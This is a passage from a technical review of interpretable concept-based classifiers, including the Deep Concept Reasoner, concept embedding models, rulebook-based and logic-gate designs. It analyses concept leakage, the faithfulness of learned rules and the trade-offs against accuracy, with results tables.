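If all digits are equally common, the remaining concepts determine the sum for 64% of pairs. For the other 36%, the best guess is right half the time. Perfect knowledge of these concepts therefore allows about 82% accuracy, but the DCR reached 92.2%. The comparison used hard scores, so the truth degrees could convey little about the missing digits. The networks must often have built a true rule for "the sum is 3" when the first image was a 0, and a false one when it was a 1.

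In the test with the full list of digits, Debot and colleagues also replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The digits determine the sum, and a scalar model with hidden layers in its label predictor then reached 100%. The DCR improved only from 90.7% to 94.1%, so it still got the sum wrong for about 6% of pairs despite having the correct digits. Correcting the digits cannot change a rule that the networks built from a misread image, although some of these errors may come from the product logic and temperature used in this comparison.

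### Concepts that change after training

Barbiero and colleagues tested a more extreme case on CelebA to imitate a change in the available concepts, for example from beards to moustaches. They trained the DCR on the three most frequent attributes. At test time, they gave it the third, fourth and fifth most frequent, so only one attribute appeared in both sets.

Logistic regression and decision trees, which received only truth degrees, predicted almost at random, while the DCR still did well. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the difference to the embeddings, which contain more information than the truth degrees about how the old and new attributes relate.

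The comparison puts the other models at a disadvantage. They need a fixed set of inputs, so the researchers filled in the missing attributes with zeros. A logistic regression trained only on zeros for the fourth and fifth attributes would have no useful weights for them.

The DCR had not trained on those two attributes either, so it could not have learned how they relate to the label. It could use the third attribute, but so could the other models. Its success therefore probably came from other information in the embeddings, as the researchers suggest. Using this information makes the model more adaptable but weakens its explanations, because a rule might contain "has a moustache" and produce the correct label even though the model never learned how moustaches relate to it.

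### A text model with rules but no concept scores

Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, applies similar rule networks to restaurant reviews, with concepts such as food, service and noise. One network gives each concept a polarity, which is near 1 if the concept favours a class and near 0 if it counts against it. Another gives it a relevance. The output of the rule for a class is

minᵢ max(1 − polarityᵢ, relevanceᵢ).

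This formula contains no concept scores, so the output depends entirely on what the two networks extract from the embeddings. It also makes the whole rule false when a concept has a polarity of 1 and a relevance of 0, whereas in a DCR an irrelevant concept has no effect.

Yang trained versions of the model with and without the concept and rule losses, using the language model BERT to process the text. The table gives percentages of correct predictions.

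| Losses used in addition to the label loss | Concepts | Rule output | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and rules | 85.85 | 65.35 | 69.26 |
| Rules only | 26.46 | 67.32 | 67.51 |
| Concepts only | 87.26 | 19.59 | 69.57 |

Without the concept loss, the model got most of the concepts wrong, yet its rule output was slightly more accurate than with the loss. Accurate rule output is therefore no evidence that the concepts in the rules mean what their names suggest. A DCR has a safeguard against this problem because its calculation uses truth degrees, but a role network that can match any truth degree weakens that safeguard.

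Yang expects a classifier that uses only the rules to perform badly because it would not make full use of the text features. A separate layer therefore computes CLMN's final label from the text features and the concept embeddings. The rule shown beside the label did not produce it, and the two can disagree. Yang does not report how often they do. The two outputs have accuracies of 65% and 69%, so they could both be correct on as few as about 35% of reviews.

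Yang interprets the gap between these accuracies as a sign that the concepts cannot fully explain some labels. But the rule output does not use the concept scores, so its accuracy does not measure how much the concepts explain.

### What the recovered rules show

Barbiero and colleagues' main evidence that a DCR learns meaningful rules is that its rules match the true ones. In the XOR task, the model recovered all four, including the one that predicts "no" when both concepts are absent. However, every rule in this task contained both concepts, and a conjunction of two crisp concepts is true only if it restates the input's values. When both concepts are absent, the only true rule containing both is "not the first and not the second". Any DCR that includes both concepts in its rule and predicts the label correctly will recover this rule, regardless of how its networks arrived at it.

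At least one concept's embedding must contain information about the other concept, as in a CEM that solves the XOR task. If each role depended only on its own concept, a "yes" rule that was true whenever exactly one concept was present would also be true when both were present.

The networks combine the two concepts to choose the roles before the model applies the logic. The recovered rule correctly describes how the concepts relate to the label, but not how the model used that relationship.

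A rule that left out an irrelevant concept would be better evidence, because a model can be accurate without leaving it out. In the Trigonometric task, the third concept does not affect the label, but both published rules include it. Barbiero and colleagues list the same three-concept rules as the ground truth, so the comparison counts them as exact matches. Each rule requires the concepts to be either all present or all absent. When the first two concepts differ, they do not determine the label, so no correct rule exists for those cases.

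The error rates of at most 0.02% in the results table compare the rounded rules only with their fuzzy versions, so a rate of 0.00% does not mean that the rules are always right. The table's caption nevertheless describes the rates as a comparison with the true rules.

The MNIST-Addition result is more impressive, because the model recovered all 100 rules of addition without labels for the individual digits. Its encoder discovered ten categories that correspond to the digits, and the rules then follow much as they do in XOR. If the truth degrees mark one digit in each image, a true rule that includes one digit per image must contain those two digits, and it is a correct rule of addition if the predicted sum is correct. The list of rules also covers only training pairs, so it omits the rules behind the model's mistakes on the test pairs.

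Mutagenicity has no known rules to compare with the DCR's. Barbiero and colleagues point out that many of the DCR's rules for mutagenic molecules contain phenols and dimethylamines, chemical groups that can be highly toxic in combination. But the rules for this task are long, so some would include these groups by chance. The researchers do not compare how often the groups appear in rules for mutagenic molecules and in rules for harmless ones.

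### Using rules to explain mistakes

A correct rule can help locate an error when one of its truth degrees is wrong. Barbiero and colleagues list four wrong predictions from the Trigonometric task and attribute them to mispredicted concepts. In all four, the first concept is absent and the second is present, so even correct concept values would not determine the label. The list does not show true and predicted values side by side. The concepts may have been correct, and the two underlying numbers so close in size that the model misidentified the larger one.

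Comparing these rules could also mislead a person:

- Not the first, the second and the third: the model predicted "yes".
- Not the first, the second and not the third: the model predicted "no".

Only the third concept differs, so it appears to determine the label, although it is irrelevant to the task.

The researchers describe an error in the XOR task as a mislabelled example that the model helped to find. But a formula generates the labels from the concepts, so it seems more likely that the encoder misread a concept, for example by scoring it as absent when the input was 0.51.

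### Stability under small changes

People are unlikely to trust an explanation that changes completely between two nearly identical inputs. Barbiero and colleagues added small random changes to test inputs and measured how much each concept's importance in the explanation changed. They repeated this with larger changes and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where zero means no change. The comparison included LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to inputs near the original, and ReluNet, a neural network that explains its own predictions locally.

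| | XOR | Trigonometric | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| LIME, applied to XGBoost | 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.592 | 1.900 |
| ReluNet | 0.939 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.995 |

The DCR's rules were very stable except on the Dot dataset, where the reported spread of 0.614 is much larger than the average. Decision trees and logistic regression always score zero because their rules or weights are the same for every input.

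This test included only changes that left the prediction the same, so a rule that just encoded the label would be perfectly stable. The results show that the rules don't vary erratically, but not that the concepts determine the label. A more direct test would keep the concept values fixed, change the rest of the input, and check whether the rule changed.

### What the counterfactuals show

Inverting any fully relevant, crisp literal makes a true conjunction false, so a sharp fall in confidence after one inversion does not show that the concept matters to the task. If the model had built the rule "soft and yellow" for a banana, making the fruit hard would stop the model from predicting "banana", even though bananas can be hard.

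A switch to a different label also depends on the new class's rule. Training puts few constraints on the rules for wrong classes, because one mismatched literal makes a rule false. With three relevant concepts and crisp values, seven of the eight possible combinations of roles give a prediction of 0, and all seven have the same label loss. Suppose the model's rule for "apple" on a photograph of a banana is "round, yellow and not soft". The counterfactual is that the fruit would have been an apple if it had been round and hard, but any of the other six false rules would have fitted the training label for this photograph just as well.

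Two published counterfactuals from the Dot task illustrate the problem:

| Original concepts | Label | Changed concepts | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First present, second absent | no | First absent, second present | yes |
| Both absent | yes | Both present | no |

Reversing both arrows in this task inverts both concepts but doesn't change the angle between the arrows, so the correct label stays the same. The original and changed concepts in each row are therefore equally likely to go with a "yes", even though the table lists each inversion as a reason for the label to change.

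This analysis assumes that the rules stay fixed while the concepts change. Barbiero and colleagues call the result a "new rule" but do not specify whether the networks recompute the roles and relevances. In a CEM, inverting a score also changes the blended embedding. If the networks then built a new rule for the banana, they might negate "yellow" when its truth degree became 0, and the label would stay the same. The label would then depend on how the networks respond to the new embedding, which a person cannot predict from the original rule.

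### From one input to the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves on any input. PyTorch Explain provides both for a DCR. Its global output lists each rule with its class and the number of inputs the rule covers.

Barbiero and colleagues say that one of the DCR's main limitations is that its global behaviour is not directly interpretable, since some users need to understand the whole model precisely. They argue that joining the rules for individual inputs approximates the global behaviour and matches known relationships. This argument is reasonable for XOR and MNIST-Addition, where the concepts determine the label. But they do not report how accurately the joined formulas predict labels for new inputs, which would be a more general test.

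The approximation fails when the concepts are incomplete. In the Dot task, all four combinations of the two concepts occur with both labels. An accurate DCR whose rules include both concepts must therefore build each of the four possible rules for some "yes" inputs. Joining these rules with "or" gives a formula that is true for every input, as is the formula for "no".

The list of rules would still be useful if it included the counts. In the Dot task, the counts would show that each combination splits about three to one between the labels. A rule that appears under two classes is good reason to suspect that something outside the listed concepts affects the label.

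Debot and colleagues later concluded that the Deep Concept Reasoner's global behaviour "cannot be inspected" because it builds a rule for each input. People therefore cannot add their own rules to the model or verify its behaviour before using it. A developer might want to guarantee, for example, that a classifier never labels a blue object an apple. Checking the rule for every training photograph would not guarantee this, because the networks could still include "blue" in the apple rule for a new photograph.

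## Designs that limit what embeddings and rules can carry

A CEM recalculates the weight on every concept for each photograph, and a DCR builds a new rule each time, so nobody can say in advance how either model will use a concept in the next photograph. Some later designs fix more of the calculation before the model receives an input, or limit how much of the input can affect it. Their results give some idea of how much these restrictions reduce accuracy.

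### Fixed vectors from a codebook

The most direct restriction on a CEM is to stop its vectors from changing between photographs. StaticCEM, the model in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models*, does this with vector quantization. In general, this technique replaces a computed vector v with the closest entry in a short stored list, called a codebook:

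q(v) = eⱼ, where j is the entry with the smallest distance ‖v − eⱼ‖.

Training determines the entries, which then stay the same for every input.

Suppose the codebook for "black wings" has two vectors, (2, 0) for present and (0, 1) for absent. If the encoder computes (2, 0.3) for one bird and (1.7, −0.2) for another, both become (2, 0), so the label predictor cannot use the difference. With two entries per concept, each concept supplies at most one bit, however long its vector is.

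The fixed vectors therefore carry the same information as hard scores. They also remove the CEM's flexibility, because with a linear label predictor the model would be linear in its scores and could no longer solve the XOR task.

To recover accuracy, StaticCEM adds a limited amount of information from the input back to the fixed vectors. It does this through a dot-product projection, and an information-bottleneck objective controls the amount. In an ordinary projection, a vector of image features h and a fixed vector e produce

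(h·e / ‖e‖²) × e.

If StaticCEM uses this form, a photograph can only stretch, shrink or reverse a concept's vector. Each concept then has one number that depends on the photograph instead of 16. The 112 numbers for the bird attributes are still more than enough to identify a species, so the limit on what the embeddings carry depends mostly on the training objective. MixCEM also uses constant vectors, but it adds a part that depends on the photograph and shrinks that part when the concept score is uncertain.

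The paper calls the added information benign leakage because it "largely preserves" the properties of a concept bottleneck while improving accuracy. This is a looser standard than Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, StaticCEM matches or surpasses the best existing methods. The paper appears to come from the Unifying Concept Representation Learning (UCRL) workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. The workshop was non-archival and limited papers to six pages, according to its *Call for Papers*, so the accuracy claim deserves less weight than the idea.

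### A penalty on everything except the concept

Another approach lets the encoder compute its representations freely but penalizes them for containing anything besides their own concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega propose it in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They point out that the usual concept loss requires a representation to contain its concept but does not require it to leave anything else out. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model also minimises

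I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ),

the information that the representation of concept i holds about the input beyond the true value of the concept. If this quantity is zero, the representation depends on the photograph only through that true value, which rules out both task leakage and interconcept leakage.

For a yes-or-no concept, the representation is a single number. The encoder computes a mean μᵢ(x), and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target is 3 for a concept that is present and −3 for one that is absent. With these choices, the penalty simplifies to

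½(μᵢ(x) − 3)² if the concept is present,

½(μᵢ(x) + 3)² if it is absent.

The full training objective is

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × sum of the penalties,

where γ sets how strictly the model must keep to the targets. When a person corrects a concept, the model can use 3 or −3 directly, because training has already pulled the representations towards those values.

A small γ still allows leakage. Suppose the encoder gives "black wings" a mean of 2.9 for crows and 3.1 for ravens. The penalty is 0.005 for each, and the noise hides most of the difference, so the best possible guess from one such number would be right 54% of the time. But if all 112 concepts had a shift of this size and independent noise, a predictor that combined them could tell the two species apart about 85% of the time.

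Almudévar and colleagues tested the model with incomplete concept lists, using concepts from twelve attribute groups for the birds and 64 of the 143 concepts for CIFAR-10. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concept list omitted the colours of the floor and wall. Much like Makonnen and colleagues, they measured leakage by comparing two classifiers, but theirs predicted each withheld attribute instead of the label. "Leakage" in the table is the percentage of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes that the representations remove.

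| | Birds, accuracy | Birds, leakage | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, leakage | Shapes3D, accuracy | Shapes3D, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 77.6 | 3.8 | 73.8 | 18.5 | 100.0 | 18.1 |
| CEM | 77.5 | 3.9 | 73.1 | 27.2 | 100.0 | 15.8 |
| Minimal, low γ | 78.3 | 3.4 | 72.4 | 18.0 | 100.0 | 2.5 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 77.4 | 2.8 | 70.8 | 18.1 | 32.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimal, high γ | 73.5 | 2.4 | 70.5 | 17.6 | 30.1 | 0.0 |

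The strictest model was 4 points less accurate than the CEM on the bird dataset and about 3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy on the bird dataset fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. However, the measured reduction in leakage on that dataset was about as large as the variation between runs, and on CIFAR-10 the strictest model leaked nearly as much as the scalar model.

Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult when images vary widely. Errors in predicting the concepts probably add to the difficulty. The encoder got about 15% of the CIFAR-10 concepts wrong, so images with the same true value often had different representations, and those differences can carry information.

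On Shapes3D, the strictest model's accuracy fell to 30.1%, close to the 29.7% of a model that passed hard concept values to its label predictor, so the listed concepts evidently carry little information about an object's shape. With a low γ, the model still reached 100% accuracy, although its representations revealed almost nothing about the withheld colours. The representations must have contained other information about the shape, which the leakage measure missed because it covers only the withheld attributes. A low value in the table therefore does not show that the representations are free of task leakage.

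In ordinary use, developers also cannot measure leakage of unannotated attributes. Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing γ with substitute measures such as the Oracle Impurity Score. That score tracked their own leakage measure fairly well, although Parisini and colleagues had found it unstable.

Corrections worked best at low and medium γ, especially when a person had corrected only some of the concepts. In ordinary scalar models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. On the animal dataset, where all the models had little leakage, the methods responded almost identically to corrections.

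Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is not a defect, because it means that predictions depend less on information outside the concepts. For Espinosa Zarlenga, such losses are why strict leakage prevention makes models impractical. Almudévar and colleagues suggest an extension that could satisfy both sides by putting the missing information into a separate, unlabelled variable. The result would be a hybrid model, but its penalty would directly push other information out of the named concepts, which the loss with all concepts corrected does not do.

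### Choosing from a fixed list of rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) of Debot and colleagues applies a similar restriction to rules. A DCR can build any rule for a new input, whereas a CMR must select one from a short rulebook learned for each class. Each rule assigns every concept a positive, negative or irrelevant role. During training, each rule is a vector that a small network decodes into these roles. After training, each concept's most likely role in each rule is fixed, so a person can print the whole rulebook.

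For each input, a selector network assigns a probability to every rule in the class's rulebook. The prediction is

P(y = 1 | x) = Σⱼ P(rule j | x) × Πᵢ ℓᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢⱼ is pᵢ if concept i is positive in rule j, 1 − pᵢ if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant.

Suppose a fruit has scores of 0.85 for "yellow", 0.10 for "round" and 0.80 for "soft", and the banana rulebook contains two rules. "Yellow and not round" has a value of 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and "yellow and not soft" has 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. If the selector gives the first rule a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the prediction for "banana" is about 0.71. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 before applying the rules.

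The training objective also encourages rules that describe typical members of the class. When the label is "yes", it multiplies the score of a selected rule by 1 for each role that agrees with the true concept value, by 0.5 for each irrelevant concept and by 0 for each contradiction. If every banana for which a rule is selected is yellow, "yellow" should become positive in that rule. If some of those bananas are soft and others are hard, softness should become irrelevant, because a positive or negative role would contradict some of the examples.

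A fixed rulebook lets a person check some properties before anyone uses the model. A verification program treats the selector's choice as unknown and tests whether a property holds for every rule the selector could pick. For example, if every apple rule contains "not blue", the model can never classify a fruit with the concept "blue" as an apple. With unrounded scores, the probability of "apple" still cannot exceed one minus the score for "blue", because the product for every apple rule contains that factor. On CelebA, Debot and colleagues used this method to verify that their model never predicts wavy hair for a face it predicts to be bald. The guarantee covers only the predicted concepts, so the model could still classify a blue fruit as an apple if the encoder failed to detect the blue.

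A person can also edit the rulebook. In one digit-addition experiment, Debot and colleagues allowed only nine rules per sum, although ten pairs of digits add up to 9. The model learned some incorrect rules as a result. In every run, when the researchers added correct rules partway through training, the model began to use them, and its own rules eventually became correct too.

### What the selector can still hide

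With crisp concept values, each rule in a rulebook is either true or false for a given input. If all the rules are true, the label must be "yes", and if all are false, it must be "no". If some are true and others false, the selector determines the label. A person can work out in advance which combinations of concepts make the label depend on the selector, but not which label each of those combinations will get.

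This can happen even with sensible rules. The banana and the mango are both soft, yellow and not round. The rulebook contains "yellow and not round" and "yellow and not soft", each of which describes some real bananas. The selector can choose the first rule for the banana, which classifies it as a banana, and the second for the mango, which classifies it as not a banana. The explanation would be that the mango is too soft to be a banana, even though the banana is also soft. Training does not discourage this, because only examples with a "yes" label have to resemble the selected rule.

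The trained models used this freedom. In the digit-addition task without concepts for 0 and 1, the remaining concepts support an accuracy of about 82%, but the CMR reached 94.7%, so the selector must have used other information about the missing digits. On CelebA, the CMR's accuracy stayed high as Debot and colleagues removed more concepts. They present this as a strength, but it also suggests that the choice of rule made up for the missing concepts.

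In the worst case, a CMR learns trivial rules that let its selector produce any label. Two rules per species would be enough on the bird dataset, one that is always true and one that is never true because it requires all 112 attributes and no bird has them all. The rulebooks allowed up to three rules per species. A person could at least spot such rules by reading the rulebook.

Restricting the selector's inputs can close this channel. For digit addition with the full list of concepts, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the concept predictions, and the model still reached 97.3%. If those predictions are also rounded, information outside the concept list can affect the label only through the encoder's mistakes. But a selector restricted in this way cannot make up for concepts missing from the list.

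The CMR was more accurate than the DCR on all six tasks, although the settings may have put the DCR at a disadvantage. It beat the CEM on four of them, including by about 5 points on complete digit addition, and trailed it by about 2 points on CelebA and 0.2 on the coloured digits. On the birds, the CMR's area under the ROC curve was 60.1%, about 3 points higher than the CEM's and 3 lower than that of a scalar model that used XGBoost to predict labels. A fixed rulebook therefore did little to reduce accuracy in these tests, partly because the selector could still use the whole input.

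*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the rulebook with rules that define some concepts in terms of others. A neural network still selects each rule using an embedding of the input, so a person tracing a label back through the rules may find several steps where the reason for choosing a rule is hidden.

### Logic gates on concept scores

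Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, do without both embeddings and a selector. They insert a layer of logic gates between the concept scores of a scalar bottleneck and its linear label predictor. Each gate unit receives two concept scores, a and b, and computes fuzzy versions of all 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs. Four of them are:

a and b = ab

a or b = a + b − ab

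exactly one of a and b = a + b − 2ab

a implies b = 1 − a + ab

The unit learns a weight gₘ for each function zₘ, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the largest weighted value:

ẑ = maxₘ gₘ × zₘ(a, b).

The label predictor then adds up these outputs with fixed weights for each class. The researchers pair the concepts at random, because learned pairs worked no better.

This design restores the scalar concept interface, and a person can inspect all the pairs, gates and weights in advance. It also removes one reason for using embeddings, because a single gate solves the XOR task without leakage between the concepts. However, the gates cannot supply information that the scores lack, so with faithful scores the model could reach at most about 75% accuracy on the Dot task.

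Vemuri and colleagues compared the model with scalar bottlenecks but not with a CEM. They used all 312 bird attributes, the 85 animal attributes, and 925 concepts from a language model for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, linear predictor | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Soft scores, predictor with a hidden layer | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
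| Hard scores, linear predictor | 63.6 | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| LogicCBM | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

The paper compares the LogicCBM with the DCR only on artificial tasks. On pictures of simple solids, where logical rules define the classes, the DCR mislabelled between 0.4% and 1.7% of images, while the LogicCBM mislabelled none. Each result comes from only two runs, and the LogicCBM's gates could express every correct rule exactly.

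Part of the LogicCBM's accuracy may come from leakage through its soft scores. Its best bird result used a weight of 0.01 on the concept loss. Raising the weight reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 47.2% at 0.1 and 41.9% at 1. On the animals, a weight of 1 reduced accuracy from 90.1% to 61.5%. But the animal annotations are the same for every member of a class, so accurate concepts should identify the class without leakage. A stronger concept loss therefore probably also made the task harder to learn. Vemuri and colleagues do not report concept accuracy, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

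In the reported results, photographs of the same class had more similar concept scores in the LogicCBM than in an ordinary scalar model. For the birds, either more accurate concepts or scores that encode the species would have this effect, so the result does not show which one caused it.

The gates are also harder to interpret than their names suggest. Suppose a unit gives "exactly one" a weight of 0.9 and "or" a weight of 0.1. "Exactly one" produces the larger weighted value for scores of 0.9 and 0.2, but "or" does when both scores are 0.95 (0.100 compared with 0.086). So the unit follows the same gate on every input only if one weight is close to 1.

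Even a clear gate can be weak evidence for a class. For example, one unit that the model associates with the ringed kingfisher represents "a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true of every bird without spotted wings.

Vemuri and colleagues leave concept embeddings for future work. They expect that adding them might reduce interpretability, because a vector has no clearly defined activation for a gate to use.

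### What each design fixes and what it costs

The four designs come from experiments with different concept lists and encoders, so the accuracy figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Design | What reaches the label predictor | What is fixed across inputs | What a person can check in advance | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticCEM | Fixed concept vectors plus limited information from the input | The concept vectors | What each concept contributes before the model adds input information | No figures in the abstract |
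| Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model | One number per yes-or-no concept, pulled towards 3 or −3 | The targets and the label predictor | The label for any combination of concepts, if the numbers stay close to their targets | Birds: 73.5% to 78.3%, depending on γ (CEM 77.5%, scalar 77.6%) |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Concept predictions and the selector's choice of rule | The rulebook | Every rule, and any property that holds whichever rule the selector picks | CelebA: 63.2% (CEM 65.4%, DCR 35.7%). Digit addition with two digits missing: 94.7% (CEM 92.9%, DCR 92.2%) |
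| LogicCBM | Gate outputs computed only from concept scores | The concept pairs, gate weights and class weights | The label for any list of concept scores, but not what else the scores encode | Birds: 81.1% (scalar 75.2%). Animals: 90.0% (scalar 88.8%) |
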